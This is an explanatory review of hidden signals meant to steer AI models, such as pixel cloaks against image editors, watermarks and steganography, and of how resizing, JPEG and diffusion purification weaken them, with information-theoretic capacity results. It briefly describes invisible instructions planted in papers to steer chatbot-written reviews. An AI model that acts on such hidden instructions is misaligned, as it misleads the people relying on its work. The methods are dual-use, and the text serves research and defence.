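# Hidden signals meant to steer AI models, and what preprocessing does to them

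## Hidden signals, the models that read them, and preprocessing

A hidden signal is a change to an image or document that people do not notice, made to affect what an AI model does with the file. Artists add faint pixel patterns to scans of their paintings so that an image generator fails to pick up their style. People who post photographs add similar patterns so that an editing model returns a spoiled picture. Conference organisers have put invisible instructions into the papers they send out so that a review written by a chatbot contains a telltale phrase. Whoever embeds the signal is the hider. The file usually changes before the model reads it: a website shrinks it, an app converts it to another format, or someone who wants the signal gone runs it through a cleaning tool. Whoever does this is the preprocessor, whether or not they know about the signal.

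Researchers disagree on whether the "attacker" is the party that alters an image or the party that cleans it afterwards. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for the first, and *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the second. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective signals in images, uses the terms "protector" and "adversary". The terms "hider" and "preprocessor" do not imply that either party is in the right.

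### One photograph, from its owner to a model

A woman wants to share a 12-megapixel phone portrait (about 4,000 by 3,000 pixels) with friends, but she doesn't want strangers to use it to generate pictures of her in places she has never been. Before posting it, she runs software that changes each pixel value by a few levels out of 255, too little for anyone to notice. This change is called a protective perturbation, or cloak, and the most that any value may change is the perturbation budget, written epsilon.

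Then she uploads the file and loses control of it. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) reports that nearly all the social networks in its sample cut the file size of large pictures by 67 to 96%, and that Instagram also scaled them down to 1350 by 1080 pixels. A test in *Stego Battlefield* (2026) had different results. Researchers uploaded ten images to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, each with a second image hidden in its pixels, and downloaded them again. X and Instagram applied no further compression, while Facebook compressed the files enough to destroy the hidden image every time. The test was small, and platforms change their settings without notice, so an owner cannot count on either result.

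Finally, a stranger downloads the portrait and types an instruction into an AI editor, which shrinks the picture again before passing it to the model. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the working size of current editors at 0.25 to 4 megapixels. A 12-megapixel photo therefore shrinks by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1 on each side, and the owner does not know by how much. At a factor of 4, each pixel that reaches the model is an average of about sixteen of the pixels she perturbed.

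Besides being edited, the portrait may be used in other ways. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar photo that a face-recognition service links to a name and a scraper adds to a training set. Against the recogniser or the editor, the signal only has to spoil the output when someone runs the model on the photo. Against a model trained on the scraped photo, it has to pull the weights in a direction that suits the person who hid it, over thousands of small updates. The training set also contains other people's pictures and perhaps older, uncloaked photos of the same person, and the trainer may routinely crop and rescale the pictures at random. Spoiling one output is easier, so success at it is weak evidence of success in training.

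### How the hider makes a perturbation

Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, write the hider's task as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(M(x),\,M(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean picture, $\delta$ the perturbation, $M$ the model and $D$ a distance between two outputs of $M$. The hider wants the model's output for the perturbed picture to be as far as possible from its output for the clean one. The constraint limits how much any single pixel value can change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can move to anything between 112 and 128.

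The hider usually does not have the model that will read the file, so they use a surrogate model, a similar one whose weights anyone can download.

The standard recipe, projected gradient descent, starts with random noise inside the budget. (With no noise at all the two outputs are identical, and the gradient gives no direction to move in.) The software runs the picture through the surrogate, computes $D$, and works backwards through the network to find, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower $D$. It moves every value one small step in the direction that raises $D$, cuts back any value that has left the budget, and repeats. In symbols, each step is

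$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta D)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the cutting back. Zhao and colleagues used 100 steps of 2/255 in a budget of 16/255, and Guo and colleagues 200 steps in a budget of 4/255. With steps of 2 and a budget of 8, the value of 120 reaches 128 after four steps in the same direction and stays there until the gradient changes sign. At the end the software rounds everything to whole numbers, since an ordinary image file stores nothing finer.

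Changes this small matter because there are so many of them. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 values. In an optimised pattern, the changes to these values all push the network's output in the same direction and add up, whereas the changes in random noise mostly cancel out. The pattern is fragile because shifting, averaging or rounding the pixels disrupts this alignment.

A signal transfers when it works on a model other than its surrogate, which is most likely when the two models share parts. Guo and colleagues optimised against the image encoder shared by three FLUX.2 editing models, and the same cloaked photos disrupted all three. They measured the disruption by editing the cloaked and clean versions of a photo with the same instruction and random seed, then comparing the two edits with LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference on which 0 means identical. At the least favourable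 shrink factor, the score was 0.463 for the smallest model and 0.386 for the largest, so the effect was weaker on the largest model even though all three share the encoder.

Someone hiding a signal in a picture can prepare for preprocessing by including it in the optimization. In expectation over transformation, the software applies a random crop, resize or compression to the perturbed picture at every step before computing the gradient, so the resulting pattern works on average across these changes. It can still be weak against some of them. With Guo and colleagues' objective, optimizing over random scales gave scores of 0.473 to 0.518 for shrink factors up to 6, but 0.382 at a factor of 8. Optimizing each step at the scale where the pattern was currently weakest raised the score at 8 to 0.466 and barely changed the scores in the middle of the range.

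### What a latent diffusion model does with a picture

Most of the image generators and editors that hiders target are latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. Engineers train these models in two stages. The first produces an autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns a picture into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into a picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced the design, describes the latent space as perceptually equivalent to the image space, meaning that the decoded picture looks the same to a viewer, though fine detail may differ. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) gives typical sizes of 512 by 512 for the picture and 64 by 64 for the latent. Each position in a Stable Diffusion latent holds four numbers, so the picture's 786,432 values shrink to 16,384.

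Diffusion operates entirely on latents. In training, software adds a random amount of noise to a picture's latent, and a large network learns to distinguish the noise from the picture. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it gradually, often over about 50 steps, with the text prompt steering each step. The decoder then turns the result into pixels.

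An image editor encodes the photo into a latent. It then denoises according to the instruction, starting either from that latent with a moderate amount of noise added or from pure noise, in which case the network also receives the photo's latent as a reference at every step. It decodes the result into an image. Newer editors use a transformer instead of the older denoising network and add noise by a slightly different rule, but the encoder and decoder do the same job.

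Hiders have attacked each of these stages. PhotoGuard, an early cloak, moves the photo's latent towards that of a plain grey image, so that everything after the encoder works from the wrong picture. AdvDM raises the denoising network's error. Anti-DreamBooth targets fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on a handful of photos of one person. The encoder takes the least compute to attack, and one attack works on every editor that shares it. Guo and colleagues left attacks on the denoiser out of their comparison because every step would have to run backwards through a network of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the result would work on only one editor.

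### The kinds of preprocessing

Cropping removes part of the picture and any signal there, and it shifts the rest. The shift makes some signals unreadable. Tang and Bharati (2026), in *PREEMPT*, cropped and resized pictures that each carried one of four invisible watermarks. Two watermarks remained intact, but for the other two the decoder got about half the bits right, which is no better than guessing.

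Resizing to a smaller size averages neighbouring pixels, which keeps coarse patterns and discards fine ones. Guo and colleagues explain that this weakens cloaks so much because the sign-of-the-gradient steps used to compute them produce a pattern close to white noise, with its energy spread evenly over all spatial frequencies. Shrinking by a factor $s$ keeps only about $1/s^2$ of that energy, so a quarter remains at half size and a sixteenth at quarter size. On two-megapixel photos, a cloak computed at full resolution changed the edit by 0.157 LPIPS with no resize, by 0.077 at half size and by 0.044 at a third. Coarser patterns survive resizing better, but people see them more easily. At one megapixel, their scale-robust cloak differed from the clean photo by an LPIPS of 0.207, against 0.067 to 0.153 for older cloaks that they optimised over random scales with the same budget.

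JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of those patterns, the fine ones most heavily. At a low quality setting, a faint, fine pattern rounds to zero. Adding noise masks the perturbation without removing it, and people mostly use it as a first step before a denoising tool. Upscaling with a super-resolution model enlarges a small picture and fills in fine detail typical of ordinary photographs, so it does not restore the hidden signal's fine detail.

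Guo and colleagues tested their own cloak and the best older one, Mist with random scales, by applying several of these operations after the resize. The scores are edit LPIPS on 40 photos at the worst of three shrink factors. Higher scores mean the cloak still disrupts the edit.

| Operation after the resize | Scale-robust cloak | Mist with random scales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Slight blur | 0.284 | 0.113 |
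| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.150 | 0.101 |
| Noise of 4/255, then JPEG 75 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Noise of 8/255, then JPEG 75 | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| One pass through encoder and decoder | 0.400 | 0.143 |

The cloaks had an advantage in the last row because Guo and colleagues had optimised them on the encoder used there. The JPEG rows are the most worrying for anyone trying to hide. Compression at a quality many websites use removed more than half of the stronger cloak's effect, and adding a little noise first left the two cloaks almost equally useless.

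Several operations in sequence can undo a cloak that withstands one of them. DF-RAP is a face cloak designed to survive the compression that social networks apply. Sun and colleagues tested it on 100 portraits and compared edits of cloaked and clean pictures. The difference was 0.461 LPIPS before any processing and 0.164 after JPEG at quality 75 and a reduction to half size. The difference for FaceLock, another face cloak in the same test, fell only from 0.383 to 0.349. Sun and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot can unintentionally weaken a cloak in the same way.

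Tang and Bharati are more optimistic, concluding that routine processing is generally not enough to defeat existing protections. JPEG, blur and brightness changes barely changed their scores. But for this test they measured how similar the processed picture was to the original, without running an edit afterwards. A cloak can leave a picture slightly different from the original by that measure and still fail to stop an editor, so the result does not really contradict the other two. Cloaks are also getting better at surviving compression. *DiE-VL* (2026) describes a cloak optimised over JPEG copies down to quality 80. At that quality, its edit score (low means a spoiled edit) was 75% below that of the rival cloak NullEdit on one editor and 23% below it on another.

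### Diffusion purification

Purification adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it. It is a form of regeneration, in which a model redraws an image, keeping its content but replacing its fine detail. There is a proof that regeneration removes invisible watermarks. The best-known purification procedure is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues developed to defend image classifiers.

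The preprocessor needs a diffusion model that suits the kind of picture, and a noise level $t^*$ between 0, which means no noise, and 1, which means nothing but noise. The first step mixes the picture with noise in one go:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z$$

Here $x_a$ is the perturbed picture, $z$ is fresh random noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. In the second step, the diffusion model gradually removes the noise, from $t^*$ back to 0. The result goes to the model that was going to read $x_a$.

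With the usual noise schedule, $t^*=0.1$ dims the picture to about 95% and adds noise with a typical size of 41 on the scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 changes no pixel value by more than 8. This works because the perturbation, though still present, is far smaller than the noise, and the denoising model fills in the kind of detail that ordinary pictures have. Nie and colleagues prove that the statistical difference between clean and perturbed pictures can only shrink as the noise grows.

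The same mathematics applies to any two sets of pictures, including photos of two different people, so preprocessing can also remove real detail. The added noise hides the perturbation first because it is faint, then freckles and small lettering, and eventually the face. The denoising model replaces each with something plausible.

So the preprocessor has to pick a noise level in between. Nie and colleagues measured a classifier's accuracy after purification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. At $t^*=0.075$ it was right on 91.03% of clean pictures and 77.43% of perturbed ones. At $t^*=0.1$ the figures were 89.02% and 81.40%. Still more noise eventually lowers both. The best level depends on the images. They used 0.15 on ImageNet photos with a budget of 4/255, and 0.4 to 0.5 on larger face pictures with a budget of 16/255.

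At high noise levels, a picture can drift into a different class as the noise is removed. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this purification error in *NADD*. Their method tolerates more noise by adding a correction that keeps the result near the original. It takes about 1 second per ImageNet picture on one data-centre GPU, compared with about 4 seconds for DiffPure.

These accuracies do not carry over directly to cloaks. The adversary in the experiments knew about the purifier and optimised the perturbations against it, which the owner of a posted portrait normally cannot do, so purification ought to work better against her cloak. But a classifier only needs the picture to remain recognisably a dog, while someone editing a portrait needs the face to remain the same person's. The purifier can therefore add less noise to a portrait.

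Purifiers that take a lot of computation do not always beat tools that take little, either. Zhao and colleagues compared JPEG with GridPure, which purifies a large picture in overlapping patches, and with IMPRESS, which adjusts a picture until the autoencoder reproduces it consistently. They edited each cleaned picture and used PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel score in decibels that rises with similarity, to compare the result with the edit of the clean original.

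Pictures cloaked with PhotoGuard scored 14.66 without cleaning, 16.39 after JPEG, 16.11 after GridPure and 14.33 after IMPRESS, which made the score slightly worse. For DiffusionGuard, a later cloak, JPEG raised the score from 15.24 to 18.35 and GridPure raised it to 16.58. GridPure took about 3 minutes per picture and IMPRESS about 12. None of the methods fully restored the score, since an uncloaked picture put through the same JPEG step scored 22.23.

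### The order of moves

Zhang and colleagues stress that the hider controls the picture only until its release and cannot re-optimise the signal afterwards. The preprocessor can choose tools at any later time, including models that did not exist when the picture was posted, and can try another if the first result looks wrong. One success is enough, because the cleaned copy stays clean, but the hider needs the signal to hold up in whatever pipeline someone uses.

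Zhao and colleagues note that an ordinary user with an off-the-shelf editor may weaken a cloak without trying to, because the editor differs from the surrogate or reconstructs the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate routine operations, which people apply without knowing about the signal, from informed countermeasures, which target it. They find that robustness claims fail most often against informed countermeasures, and that most published tests don't include them.

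Someone hiding a signal in a picture can prepare for routine processing. *Stego Battlefield* suggests uploading a picture, downloading it again, working out the platform's compression from the difference, and training the signal to survive it. It adds that the platform could respond by varying its compression at random. The hider can't prepare this way for a purifier that someone will choose later.

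### Capacity, robustness and detectability

Any hidden signal has three properties that tend to trade off against one another. Capacity is the number of bits it can carry within a given budget, robustness is how much of its effect remains after preprocessing, and detectability is how well a test can tell files with a signal from files without one. Capacity matters most when the signal is a message that must be decoded exactly. According to *Stego Battlefield*, a single sentence can take thousands of bits, and two of the five methods it covers for hiding text never recovered a message without error. A signal that people can't see may still be easy for a test to detect. On the method that hid images with the least visible trace, the best detectors scored above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. However, those detectors had trained on examples of the same method, and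 a detector that scored 0.98 on the hiding method it had trained on scored 0.01 on another. A preprocessor who does not know what kind of signal to expect may therefore do better to process every file without trying to detect signals first, which is called sanitization. There are formal results on how far a hider can improve all three properties at once, at least for simple kinds of signal.

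## What theory says about capacity, robustness and detectability

Information theory, the mathematics of how many bits a noisy channel can carry, can be used to calculate how much data a watermark designer could hide in a file if an opponent tried as hard as possible to destroy the hidden data. For simple kinds of file, this limit is known exactly. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) derived it by treating hiding as a game between a player who hides data and a player who tries to destroy it, each limited in how much they can change the file. Most later theory builds on that game. The second player, called the "warden" in some of these papers, is the preprocessor.

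### The hiding game

A hider alters an original file, called the cover, so that it carries a message, with an average distortion of at most $D_1$. A preprocessor may then distort the marked file further, by at most $D_2$ on average, before a decoder designed by the hider tries to read the message. Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per symbol of cover, at which the decoder's chance of error falls to zero as the cover gets longer, whatever the preprocessor does within $D_2$. The limits are needed because the hider could otherwise replace the cover with the message, and the preprocessor could delete the file.

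Liu and Li (2026), in *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, restate the 2003 result as

$$C=\max_{P_{U,X|S,K}}\;\min_{A_{Y|X}}\;\big[\,I(U;Y|K)-I(U;S|K)\,\big]$$

Here $S$ is the cover, $X$ the marked file, $Y$ the file after preprocessing, and $K$ whatever the hider and the decoder share in advance. $A$ is the preprocessor's method, written as the probability of each output for each input. $U$ is a codeword, a pattern from a codebook that the decoder also has. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. $I(U;Y|K)$ is the number of bits the processed file still reveals about the codeword, and $I(U;S|K)$ is the number the hider gives up because the codeword has to suit the cover. The hider and the preprocessor choose their methods to make the difference large and small, respectively.

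The maximum is outside the minimum because the hider moves first. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) compares three orders of play. In the first, the hider fixes both the embedding method and the decoder before the preprocessor acts. In the second, the hider fixes only the embedding method beforehand and adapts the decoder once the damage is known. In the third, the preprocessor commits before the hider designs anything. The rate the hider can count on stays the same or rises from each order to the next. In many games the order doesn't matter, but here the changes the preprocessor can make depend on the file the hider sent, and Huo and Xiang point out that the usual guarantee of the same value for every order then fails. They define capacity by the first order, the worst for the hider, because real systems work that way.

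### A worked example with coin flips

The formula is easiest to follow for a cover made of fair coin flips, with distortion measured as the share of bits that change. Wang and Moulin use this case in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. The lowest-order bits of the colour values in a noisy photo behave roughly like coin flips, and a 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 of them.

The calculation needs the binary entropy function,

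$$h(t)=-t\log_2 t-(1-t)\log_2(1-t),$$

which measures the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $t$. It is 0 when $t=0$ and 1 when $t=\tfrac12$. With $d=1-2^{-h(D_2)}$, the capacity is

$$C=\begin{cases}\dfrac{D_1}{d}\,\big[h(d)-h(D_2)\big] & \text{if } D_1< d\\[2mm] h(D_1)-h(D_2) & \text{if } d\le D_1\le \tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Suppose the hider may flip one bit in ten, so $D_1=0.1$. If the preprocessor does nothing, $D_2=0$ and $d=0$, and the lower line gives $C=h(0.1)=0.469$ bits per bit of cover. The hider encodes the message in the choice of which tenth of the bits to flip, and a long cover of $n$ bits allows about $2^{0.469n}$ such choices.

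Now let the preprocessor flip one bit in ten as well. Then $h(D_2)=0.469$ and $d=1-2^{-0.469}=0.278$. Since $D_1$ is smaller than $d$, the upper line applies. With $h(0.278)=0.852$,

$$C=\frac{0.1}{0.278}\,(0.852-0.469)=0.138.$$

If the preprocessor flips three bits in ten, $h(D_2)=0.881$, $d=0.457$ and $h(d)=0.995$, so $C=(0.1/0.457)(0.995-0.881)=0.025$.

| Preprocessor's limit $D_2$ | $d$ | Share of the cover the hider uses | Capacity per bit of cover | Total for 786,432 bits |
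|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.469 | 368,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 36% | 0.138 | 108,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.457 | 22% | 0.025 | 19,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |

When the preprocessor may change half the bits ($D_2=0.5$), it can replace every bit with a random one, which destroys the hidden signal. Below that limit, the hider can always get some information through, even if it may change only a third as many bits as the preprocessor.

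The hider can keep a positive rate by concentrating the flips in part of the cover. When $D_1=D_2=0.1$, spreading them evenly gives a rate of $h(0.1)-h(0.1)=0$. The better plan leaves 64% of the cover alone and flips 27.8% of the bits in the remaining 36%, where the signal is then stronger than the damage. This depends on the preprocessor not knowing which 36% the hider chose. A preprocessor who knew could make all its flips there, changing 27.8% of those bits too, and bring the rate back to zero. This is one reason hiding schemes need a secret key, a random choice that the hider and the decoder share and the preprocessor doesn't know.

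Capacity is also higher if the decoder has the original cover. With $D_1=D_2=0.1$, Huo and Xiang's formula for that case gives 0.211 bits, compared with 0.138 without the cover.

### Covers that vary continuously

Pixel values are numbers on a scale, so a closer model of a picture draws each value from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and measures distortion as the average squared change. When both distortions are small compared with the variation in the cover, the capacity is close to

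$$C\approx\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)$$

bits per value. Equal budgets leave half a bit. In this case the decoder does just as well without the original. Cohen and Lapidoth solved the Gaussian game independently and, as Huo and Xiang note, corrected an error in the 2003 derivation.

By Huo and Xiang's formula, the Gaussian capacity stays positive until $D_2$ reaches $(\sigma+\sqrt{D_1})^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the cover. They write that it vanishes once $D_2$ reaches $\sigma^2+D_1$, but that does not follow from the formula. For a picture whose values typically vary by 60 levels and a signal of 8 levels, a preprocessor limited by squared error would need errors of about 68 levels to be sure of removing the signal. Errors that large exceed the picture's own contrast and would ruin it.

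Capacity is an upper limit, and according to *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (2003), many systems at the time operated far below it.

### What it means for a signal to be undetectable

The game so far doesn't stop a test from detecting the signal. Steganography, which hides a message so that nobody suspects there is one, therefore needs a further condition. Christian Cachin proposed the one now in general use, which compares the probability distribution of ordinary covers, $P_c$, with that of files carrying a message, $P_s$. If the two are identical, no test can do better than guessing, however much computing power it uses. If they differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathcal D(P_s\|P_c)$, a measure of how different two distributions are, limits how well a test can do.

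El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, spell out the link. A detector makes two kinds of error, false alarms at a rate $\alpha$ and misses at a rate $\beta$. For the best possible detector,

$$\alpha+\beta=1-V(P_s,P_c),\qquad V(P_s,P_c)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathcal D(P_s\|P_c)},$$

where $V$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Blind guessing gives $\alpha+\beta=1$. A hider who keeps the divergence below 0.02 keeps $V$ below 0.1, so that even the best detector has $\alpha+\beta$ of at least 0.9.

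The divergence has to stay small for the whole file. Cachin's looser definition for long files only requires the divergence per symbol to shrink to zero. Wang and Moulin object that the total can still grow without limit, in which case the detector eventually succeeds, and they think it misleading to call such a scheme perfectly secure. Their objection seems arithmetically right to me, since a thousandth of a bit per symbol adds up to a thousand bits over a million symbols, which is a lot of evidence.

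Wang and Moulin show that perfect security is possible at a positive rate. Their scheme uses a watermarking code that keeps the number of each symbol in the cover unchanged. The hider shuffles the cover with a secret permutation, embeds the message and undoes the shuffle. If the cover's symbols are independent draws from one distribution, every ordering of the same symbols is equally likely. The secret shuffle makes the marked file equally likely to be any of those orderings too, so marked and unmarked files have the same distribution. Requiring perfect security doesn't reduce capacity when the cover is a sequence of fair random bits, because a fair bit stays fair when it is flipped with any fixed probability, but it can reduce capacity for other covers.

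However, a random permutation of 786,432 positions needs a key of about 18 bits per bit of cover, which is far longer than the message it protects. The coin-flip case has a construction with a shorter key, $h(D_2)$ bits per position. Even then, with $D_1=D_2=0.1$, each position the hider uses needs 0.469 bits of key to carry 0.383 bits of message.

Real detectors are weaker than the best possible one, and *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) treats capacity as a property of the particular detector as much as of the channel. One example is a detector that flags any string with more ones than zeros. It passes 11 of the 16 strings of length four, and at least half of the strings of any length, so on a noiseless channel it reduces what the hider can send by at most one bit in total. The paper also considers noise added before the detector, as happens when a website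 compresses a file and then scans it. The detector passes 1100, but if noise flips the last bit, the string becomes 1101 and is flagged. Routine compression can therefore turn a signal that would have passed a test into one that the test catches.

### The square root law

The number of bits a hider can embed at a given risk of detection grows with the square root of the cover's size, so the rate per element falls as the cover gets larger. In an example from El-Arsh and colleagues, a cover four times as large holds only twice as many bits at the same risk.

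The number of changes a hider can make without becoming easier to detect grows roughly with the square root of the cover's size, because evidence accumulates across the cover. Suppose the hider changes a fraction $b$ of the cover's $n$ elements, and each change disturbs the cover's statistics slightly. The total divergence from the original statistics then grows roughly as $nb^2$. When $n$ quadruples, $b$ must halve to keep the divergence constant, so the number of changes, $nb$, only doubles. Random variation, which can mask the changes, grows at the same rate. For example, the number of heads typically strays from its expected value by about 50 in 10,000 coin flips and by about 100 in 40,000.

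El-Arsh and colleagues describe the law as valid for any method of embedding and detection. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, are right to advise taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because Wang and Moulin's scheme carries a payload proportional to $n$. The two results rest on different assumptions. Wang and Moulin's hider knows the exact distribution of covers and reproduces it, so no evidence builds up. The law assumes a hider who leaves a small flaw with every change, as usually happens with photographs, because nobody knows their exact distribution. Che and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing views of what counts as a realistic algorithm.

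Che and colleagues also found that a sender can hide more when the listener is unsure how noisy the channel is. In their model, the sender either transmits or stays silent, and the listener tries to tell which through a noisy channel. If everyone knows the noise level exactly, the sender can get about $\sqrt n$ bits through undetected in $n$ uses of the channel. If everyone knows only the range the noise level lies in, the sender can get through an amount proportional to $n$, because the listener can't tell a faint transmission from slightly higher noise. By analogy, signals hidden in photographs may be protected because the detector doesn't know how noisy the particular camera was, but Che and colleagues prove nothing about photographs.

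Published methods for hiding data in images embed much more than El-Arsh and colleagues' limit allows. The researchers explain that their limit assumes a perfect detector, which may not exist yet. So a method that escapes today's detectors may have no theoretical protection against better ones.

### One file and an unknown preprocessor

The 2003 theory assumes that the preprocessor treats every symbol independently in the same way, and that the decoder knows how. The decoder could plausibly know this when the cover is very long, because the hider can put a few known test symbols at the start and the decoder can work out the preprocessor's method from what happened to them. These assumptions are poor for a single picture that someone crops, shrinks and compresses once.

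Liu and Li drop both parts of it. In their version the channel works once, in any way at all, and the decoder knows only that the preprocessor's method belongs to some set. They build the decoder as though the preprocessor always used one reference method, and then bound how badly it can do against the others. When the hider always keeps within $D_1$, a simplified form of their bound is

$$P_e\;\le\;N\cdot L\cdot 2^{-\Delta}+\epsilon$$

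$P_e$ is the worst-case chance of failure and $L$ is the number of possible messages. The margin $\Delta$ is the number of bits the processed file reveals about the codeword, minus the number the hider used to fit the codeword to the cover. $N$ is the number of representative methods needed for every method in the set to behave within $\epsilon$ of one of them.

Not knowing the method therefore reduces the margin by about $\log_2 N$ bits. If the preprocessor uses one of 1,000 known tools, the reduction is about 10 bits. If it may flip each bit of a 786,432-bit cover independently, with any probabilities, Liu and Li's estimate of $N$ gives a reduction of about 100 bits for $\epsilon=0.01$, which is still trivial. But if it may apply any transformation to the picture as a whole, the estimate of $N$ becomes so large that the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Hiding may still work against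 such a preprocessor, but the hider has no guarantee without some idea of which tools to expect. Optimising a signal over random crops and resizes has the same weakness.

### How many bits steering needs

Judged only by the number of bits required, steering a model looks easy. Choosing one of $M$ behaviours takes $\log_2 M$ bits, or about 10 for 1,000 behaviours. Liu and Li's bound adds 10 bits for 1,000 possible preprocessing tools and about 7 to bring the chance of failure down to 1%, for a margin of roughly 27 bits. The coin-flip picture still had room for 19,500 bits after the preprocessor had flipped three bits in ten, so even a hidden sentence, which can take a few thousand bits, would fit.

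Purification doesn't obviously change the count. A cloak that uses its full budget of 8 levels on every value has an average squared size of 64. The noise that DiffPure adds at $t^*=0.1$ has a typical size of 41 levels, which gives a squared size of about 1,680. The Gaussian formula then allows at most 0.027 bits per value, or about 21,000 bits over a 512 by 512 picture. The denoising step can only lower that limit, since it can't restore lost information, but the noise alone leaves room for far more than 27 bits.

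The counting is correct, but capacity assumes a decoder designed for the hidden signal. The formula takes its maximum over codebooks that the hider and the decoder share. When a hider steers a model, the model is the decoder. Someone else trained it for another purpose, so there is no reason to expect it to respond to a codeword buried under noise five times its size. This matches the version of Huo and Xiang's game in which the hider moves first, except that the hider can't choose the decoder. Removing that choice can't raise the maximum, so the classical capacity is still an upper bound, but the hider may fall far short of it.

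A model could in principle ignore every change that people can't see, which would make the steering capacity zero. Working cloaks show that present models are far from this. A hider with a good surrogate model can in effect look up part of the codebook that training happened to produce, but has to guess at it when the target model is unknown. None of these papers proves a theorem for a decoder that the hider neither designed nor knows, so for now only experiments can show how much of a signal transfers.

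An artist who posts a cloaked painting also shares no secret key with the models that will read it, so the guarantees of Wang and Moulin's keyed schemes don't apply. Che and colleagues need no key, but they assume that the detector receives a noisier version of the signal than the intended receiver does. The reverse is true of a posted picture, because the preprocessor gets the file as the hider left it and the model gets whatever the preprocessor passes on.

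Even a key might not do much to hide a signal, because steering has a visible result. Suppose a model shows some behaviour on a share $p$ of files without the signal and on nearly every file with it. A preprocessor with a copy of the model can run it on each file and flag those that set off the behaviour. The false alarm rate is $p$ and there are almost no misses, so $\alpha+\beta$ is about $p$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the distributions of files with and without the signal barely overlap, however the signal is hidden in the pixels.

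In Cachin's simplest scheme, the hider and the receiver agree on a hash function, which turns any file into a short number, and the hider searches a stock of innocent files for one whose number equals the message. The hider changes no pixels, and the scheme is perfectly secure as long as the messages are random. A hider could steer a model the same way, by searching ordinary photographs for one that happens to make it misbehave. But this hider wants the same result every time, so the chosen files all come from a small part of the distribution, and a defender can find them by running the model. This test works less well against signals meant for training, where one file has little observable effect.

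By the square root law, a fixed payload is harder to detect in a larger picture. If a 27-bit payload needs a fixed number of changes $k$, the divergence is roughly $k^2/n$ in a picture with $n$ values. Cloaks become easier to detect as the picture grows, because the usual recipe pushes a large share of the values to the edge of the budget, and the number of changes then grows with $n$. They need such a large signal because they have to move a network that was never designed to read it, whereas a decoder built for the signal would need only a few well-coded bits. Detectors that work against some of these signals already exist.

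I think the classical theory fits worst in how it limits the preprocessor. The limit, $D_2$, is measured in changed bits or squared differences between pixels. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may produce a large squared error, though nobody would notice the shift. Regeneration can change nearly every value and still return something the user is happy with. Huo and Xiang's paper is useful because it sets separate limits on how far the preprocessor may change the signal and how far it may change the signal's meaning. The paper groups signals into classes of synonyms, which are different files that mean the same thing.

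One of their examples, the coin-flip cover with $D_2=\tfrac12$, shows how much the capacity depends on the second limit, which concerns meaning. If only the signal limit applies, the preprocessor can erase everything and the capacity is zero. If each of the two symbols has its own meaning and the preprocessor may not change any meaning, it can't alter the file, and the capacity returns to $h(D_1)$, or 0.469 bits for $D_1=0.1$. Pictures are harder for the hider because a great many files share each meaning. A preprocessor that may swap a picture for any other with the same meaning can pick one at random, which erases whatever the hider encoded in the choice among them. Only a change of meaning would survive, and the hider may not make one. The proof that regeneration removes invisible watermarks establishes a version of this.

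Huo and Xiang do not claim that hiding information at the level of meaning is better or worse in general than hiding it in the classical way. A limit on changes of meaning restricts the preprocessor. But when the hider can work only with whole classes of synonyms, swapping synonyms within a class uses up some of the allowed distortion without carrying any hidden information. In a toy case with three symbols, two of them synonyms, the approximate capacity they calculated fell from 0.298 to 0.266 bits when one synonym was rare, and to 0.187 bits when the two were equally common.

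Applying this theory to AI models takes one more step, which is my own inference. In the theory, the hider, preprocessor and receiver all use the same classes. A cloak is possible because people and models use different ones. It moves the picture into a different class for the model while leaving it in the same class for a human viewer. A preprocessor who redraws the picture only has to keep it in the same class for the human viewer, and if the model also puts the redrawn version in the class of the uncloaked original, the cloak no longer works. How often that happens has to be measured. The hider's best hope is a signal that a redraw would have to keep because people would notice its absence, but it is hard to call such a signal hidden.

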